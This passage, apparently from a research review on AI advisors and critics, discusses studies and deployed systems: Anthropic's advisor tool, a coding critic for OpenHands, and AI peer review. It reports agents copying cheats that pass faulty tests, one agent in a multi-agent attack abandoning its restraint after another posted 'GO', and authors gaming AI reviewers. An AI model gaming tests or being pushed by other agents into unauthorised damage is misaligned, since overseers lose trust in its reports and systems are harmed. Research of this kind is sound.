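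Permission can't fully explain the cheating, because most agents also copied a cheat that the automated check had marked as rejected. Vaid then replaced the check with an AI reviewer. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

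Honest warnings could undo much of the damage if they came before the cheat had been accepted. When a teammate's message pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if it showed that the cheat had already been accepted. In another experiment without verdicts, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. These warnings were in the team chat, and a similar note in the record made almost no difference.

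Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other tasks or versions. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. The tasks also made cheating unusually tempting. Agents in ordinary work can often succeed honestly, so they would probably copy cheats less often.

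Some incidents outside such experiments show signs of the same pattern. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a shared library automatically saved every proof that passed the checker, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Robinson and colleagues recount that during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised damage, but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" on a message board. It isn't clear how strongly such behaviour spread in that attack, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. To find the message board, the agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat already.

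### A test for lasting effects

Most of these experiments measured agents while they could still see the bad advice or example. To find out whether an advisor has changed an agent's later behavior, researchers need to remove the advisor, change the task, and compare the agent with one that never had an advisor.

Vaid came closest to this, with a shared record in place of an advisor. Agents solved one problem with either an accepted cheat or nothing in the record, and then faced a new problem with an empty record. In one version they continued in the same conversation. In another, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The table gives the share that cheated on the new problem:

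| What carried over | After an accepted cheat | After an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Notes only | 39% | 32% |

The effect was large within a conversation, but the 7-point difference with notes could easily be chance. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Those networks never marked a cheat as accepted, which may be why the cheating did not continue.

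An advisor's influence on an agent can persist in the conversation, in saved notes or, if the agent continues to train, in its parameters. A full test would identify which of these holds any lasting effect. Researchers can delete the conversation first, then the notes, and repeat the test after each deletion. If the agent's parameters are fixed, deleting both returns it to its original state, but the advisor's influence may remain elsewhere. In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, cheating continued after the original cheater had left because each new agent read code from the one before. Changes to parameters, such as those that led ShapeLLM's opponents to cooperate with a player that exploited them, are harder to undo.

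The agent without an advisor should get the same amount of practice, since practice alone can change an agent's behaviour. A third group could get neutral messages, like the neutral lessons in Madmoun and Lahlou's games, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reading more text. If the task is a game, researchers should also use a new opponent, because the old one may have learned to expect certain behaviour.

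These experiments should measure both how often agents succeed and how they behave. An agent that has become dependent on its advisor would do worse than one that never had an advisor. But an agent that has learned to bluff might do better, and anyone who measured only its success rate would conclude that the advisor had taught it well.

The test also needs more agents than Vaid used. Vaid's comparison with notes had 168 in each group, but a study would need about 730 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 32% and 39%.

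## Evidence from deployed systems and field trials

AI critics and advisors now give feedback on real code and conference papers. Deployed systems provide much larger samples than most experiments, but it is harder to tell whether a decision was right. Developers therefore often rely on benchmarks or signs of approval, such as a comment that leads to a change.

### How Anthropic's advisor tool works

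A developer who uses the tool picks an agent to do the task and an advisor that is at least as capable. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a consultation goes as follows:

1. The agent decides to ask for advice in the middle of its work. Its request contains no question.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole record so far, including the developer's instructions, the conversation, the results of the agent's tools and anything the agent has just written.
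3. The advisor writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. It can't run commands, open files or search the web.
4. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and passes only the advice to the agent.
5. The agent continues the task, and can follow the advice or not.

The agent sends the advisor an empty request, so it can't slant the question or leave out awkward facts. But the advisor can't look at anything the agent never opened, so it has to guess if the bug is in a file the agent skipped.

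Anthropic suggests telling coding agents to consult the advisor before they start writing, when they are stuck and before they declare the work finished. Under the suggested instructions, the agent should give the advice "serious weight" but depart from it if a step fails or a source contradicts it. If the agent's own findings conflict with the advice, it should ask again before switching. Giving advice this much weight makes sense when the advisor is stronger and has the same goal, but would be risky with the hostile advisors that Robinson and colleagues tested.

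When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the developer receives its advice encrypted, so the agent can read it but the developer can't. A developer who wants to know why the agent changed course has to use an advisor whose advice is readable, such as the older Claude Opus 4.8. This matters for oversight because people can't use the advice as a record of what went wrong if they can't read it.

### What Anthropic's own tests show

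When Anthropic launched the tool in April 2026, the largest gain it reported was on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Chance can't explain a difference that large over so many questions. But the advised agent cost more to run, and Anthropic didn't report what Haiku would have scored alone if the same money had been spent on extra attempts. Haiku with its advisor scored 29% lower than Sonnet, a larger model, did without one, but cost 85% less per task.

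With an Opus advisor, Sonnet gained 2.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, or about eight more problems out of 300, and its cost per task fell by 11.9%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the advisor's effect, because Sonnet alone could reason before acting, while Sonnet with the advisor had reasoning turned off and received Anthropic's suggested instructions. Turning off reasoning may account for part of the saving, and the instructions for part of the gain. The advisor may also have helped by more than 2.7 points, with the loss of reasoning offsetting some of the benefit.

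The current documentation has newer figures on what happens when developers push agents to ask for advice more often:

| Change | Agent and tasks | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder if the agent hasn't asked by its second turn | Haiku 4.5 | About +7 points |
| | Sonnet | None measurable |
| | Opus | Slightly lower |
| Instructions that require advice before the first edit | Haiku 4.5, coding | About +7.5 points |
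| | Haiku 4.5, web browsing | About −4 points |
| | Opus, tasks where it asked too rarely | About +7 to +10 points |
| | Opus, mixed tasks | About zero |

More advice therefore isn't always better, even from a capable advisor that shares the agent's goal. Timing seems to be one reason. On tasks where agents normally first asked for advice at turn seven or later, those reminded at turn two did 3 to 4 points worse. An advisor consulted that early may know little about the problem, and the early consultation can replace a better one later. Polezhaev and colleagues also found that advice from the same critic could hurt at one step and help at the next.

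Anthropic gives no sample sizes for most of these figures. In one test with a stated sample size, 40 tasks per setting, limiting the advisor to 2,048 tokens cut its output to about a seventh with no detectable loss of accuracy. But if the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference between two settings has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the test could have missed a serious loss.

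A developer's benchmark can show that a combination of models works on particular tasks. It is weaker evidence about which part of the combination helped, and the developer chooses which benchmarks to publish. The figures are also net changes, so they don't separate recovery (wrong decisions corrected) from disruption (right decisions made wrong). Anthropic recommends that customers test the agent alone, the agent with an advisor, and the advisor's model alone on the customers' own tasks and compare the results. They should keep the reasoning settings the same in all three runs.

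### A critic trained on real coding sessions

The critic that Wang and colleagues built for coding agents shows how different customers' tasks can be from benchmarks. They collected 151,837 pieces of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. They could measure code survival for only 4% of these and determine the merge outcome of a proposed change for only 6%.

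To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 label every piece of work for 24 features, which the critic also learned to predict. The table compares this critic with critics trained in other ways. The last column shows how often each critic picked a successful attempt from eight attempts at a SWE-bench problem, counting only problems that some attempts solved and others didn't.

| Critic | AUROC for code survival in real sessions | Success rate of chosen attempts |
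|---|---|---|
| Trained on benchmark tasks only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Real sessions, outcomes only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Real sessions, outcomes and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark tasks was no better than guessing on real sessions. It was also worse than a random choice on SWE-bench, even though it had trained on similar tasks.

The best critic's gain of 15.9 points over random choice may exaggerate how well it judges code. It chose among eight attempts, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. When it chose among four attempts by the same model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the critic favouring the model that solved more of these problems.

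An AUROC of 0.69 is also modest. About 54% of the real sessions in the test counted as successes, compared with 60% of those the critic predicted would succeed. Out of 1,000 such sessions, the critic would flag roughly 220, about 150 of them failures and 70 successes, and would miss about two thirds of the failures. Some sessions counted as failures might contain good work, since users can rewrite sound code for their own reasons.

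The critic is now an experimental feature of OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. OpenHands can also use the critic's scores to send an agent back to review its work, up to three times, although this option is off by default. When it is on, the agent gets a message with the score and any suspected problems if the critic's estimate is below 60% for the chance of success or above 75% for the chance of a specific problem.

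This is close to the warning Vasudev and colleagues tested, which often made agents worse even though their critic was much more accurate. But OpenHands waits until the agent says it has finished, so the critic can't derail a run in its first few steps. With the rough numbers above, sending back every flagged session would help if the agent's rate of repairing flagged failures were more than about half its rate of spoiling flagged successes. That seems achievable, but the numbers may be different at the product's cutoffs. Wang and colleagues tested the critic for choosing attempts, stopping early and selecting training data, but not for sending agents back to revise.

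### Why an accepted comment is weak evidence

Another common measure is how often people act on a critic's comments. OpenAI's figure for its Codex reviewer is 52.7%, which suggests that developers don't regard the comments as noise. But an author might have found the same bug anyway by running the tests. Some authors change a line just to close the discussion, and some changes break code that worked. If the author is an AI agent, acceptance is even weaker evidence that the comment helped, since many models revise their work in response to any plausible objection.

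The acceptance rate also leaves out everything the critic missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The acceptance rate is 60% however many of the other 800 papers are acceptable. If none are, the reviewers found every acceptable paper. If all are, the reviewers found 120 of 920, or 13%.

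The overlap between reviewers can narrow this range. Call the reviewers A, B and C. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer was the only one to nominate 30, each pair shared 6 that the third reviewer passed over, and all three nominated 12. Now consider only the papers that C passed over. B nominated 36 acceptable ones, and A nominated 6 of those, or one in six. If A's misses are independent of B's, A also found one in six of the acceptable papers that B missed. A found 30 of these, so there must have been 180, and both reviewers missed 150. Together, the three reviewers found

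$$\frac{120}{120 + 150} \approx 44\%$$

of the acceptable papers. If A and B tend to miss the same papers, as the shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggest, the true share is lower still.

A company could apply the same method to code review by running several reviewers on the same changes. It could also have people check a sample of the code that no reviewer flagged. In the example, experts who read 192 of the other 800 papers would expect to find at least 36 acceptable ones.

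### AI feedback to human reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI feedback to human reviewers at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each selected review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers got private suggestions about an hour after they submitted a review, and could ignore them.

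The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. Of 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because the system skipped some selected reviews, mostly those it rated as already good. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all selected reviews, so the feedback led to about 13 extra revisions per hundred selected reviews.

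The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review to the original in 89 of 100 pairs. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result describes the cases where the feedback had the most influence. Thakkar and colleagues also didn't have anyone judge revisions from the control group, which might have been improvements too. They point out that earlier research found that length sways people who rate reviews.

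The effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 31.7% changed a score during the discussion with authors, compared with 30.6% of those who got none. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The acceptance rate is a poor test of the decisions, because feedback could lead a conference to accept better papers without changing how many it accepts. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, so there is room for improvement. Having a second committee judge a sample of papers would test more directly whether feedback makes decisions more consistent, though consistent decisions can still be wrong.

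In a newer trial, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited help from them. Reviews were again longer with help allowed, by 5.5% to 7%, but scores, reviewers' confidence and final decisions hardly differed. In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, so the trial probably understates whatever effect the models have.

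### AI reviews compared with human ones

Conferences have also begun to use AI models as reviewers. AAAI-26 added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure in their study.

Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that some of those measures relied on ChatGPT to judge reviews by Claude Opus, and that AI models make similar judgments. Former editors also compared the reviews, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth. Li also worries about the extra work for authors, who normally have to answer every comment. At AAAI-26, authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point. In a survey there, they preferred the AI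 reviews on more criteria than they preferred the human ones, but said the AI reviews' main faults were weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity.

In Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 articles that leading journals had already published, and recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews. The rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws planted in the articles' methods or statistics, whereas the best model in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's study found 99% of known errors in policy papers. The difference may come from the models, the type of flaw, or the instructions, since a model writing a general review may search less thoroughly for a single error.

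Authors can also exploit AI reviewers. The ICML 2026 paper *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. This resembles the reward hacking in the essay experiment, except that here someone gains from the higher score.

### Eight AI reviewers on one paper

Adding more AI reviewers should help if they notice different problems. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models'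 scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors.

A simple formula shows why eight reviewers can be worth so few. If every reviewer is equally accurate and any two have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ reviewers is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

reviewers with independent errors. Eight reviewers are worth 3.0 independent ones if $\rho$ is about 0.24, and 2.4 if it is about 0.33. The total can never exceed $1/\rho$, so even a hundred such reviewers would be worth only three or four independent ones. Human reviewers' errors are correlated too, so these values are only illustrative.

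According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews of the papers, but no closer to the human ratings. Similarly, discussion added little to independent answers in *Debate or Vote*. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scoring.

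*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of human grant reviewers in which members of the same panel also agreed more after discussion, while different panels agreed less. If two panels move further apart, at least one must be moving away from the right answer, or towards it more slowly than the other.

The shared errors also affected the final decision. Nine AI models played the role of the area chair, who reads the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Part of this difference is expected because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews. The main count of missed weaknesses also gave the AI reviewers no credit for valid problems that only they noticed. The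 study therefore can't show that the human reviewers were right, but it is good evidence that eight AI reviews contain much less information than eight independent reviews would.

The same caution applies to people who use AI to investigate other AI systems, as METR did. GPT-5.6 Sol often readily adopted the agents' viewpoint. If a second model had done the same, its agreement would have been weak confirmation, so the investigators would still have had to check important claims against the original records.
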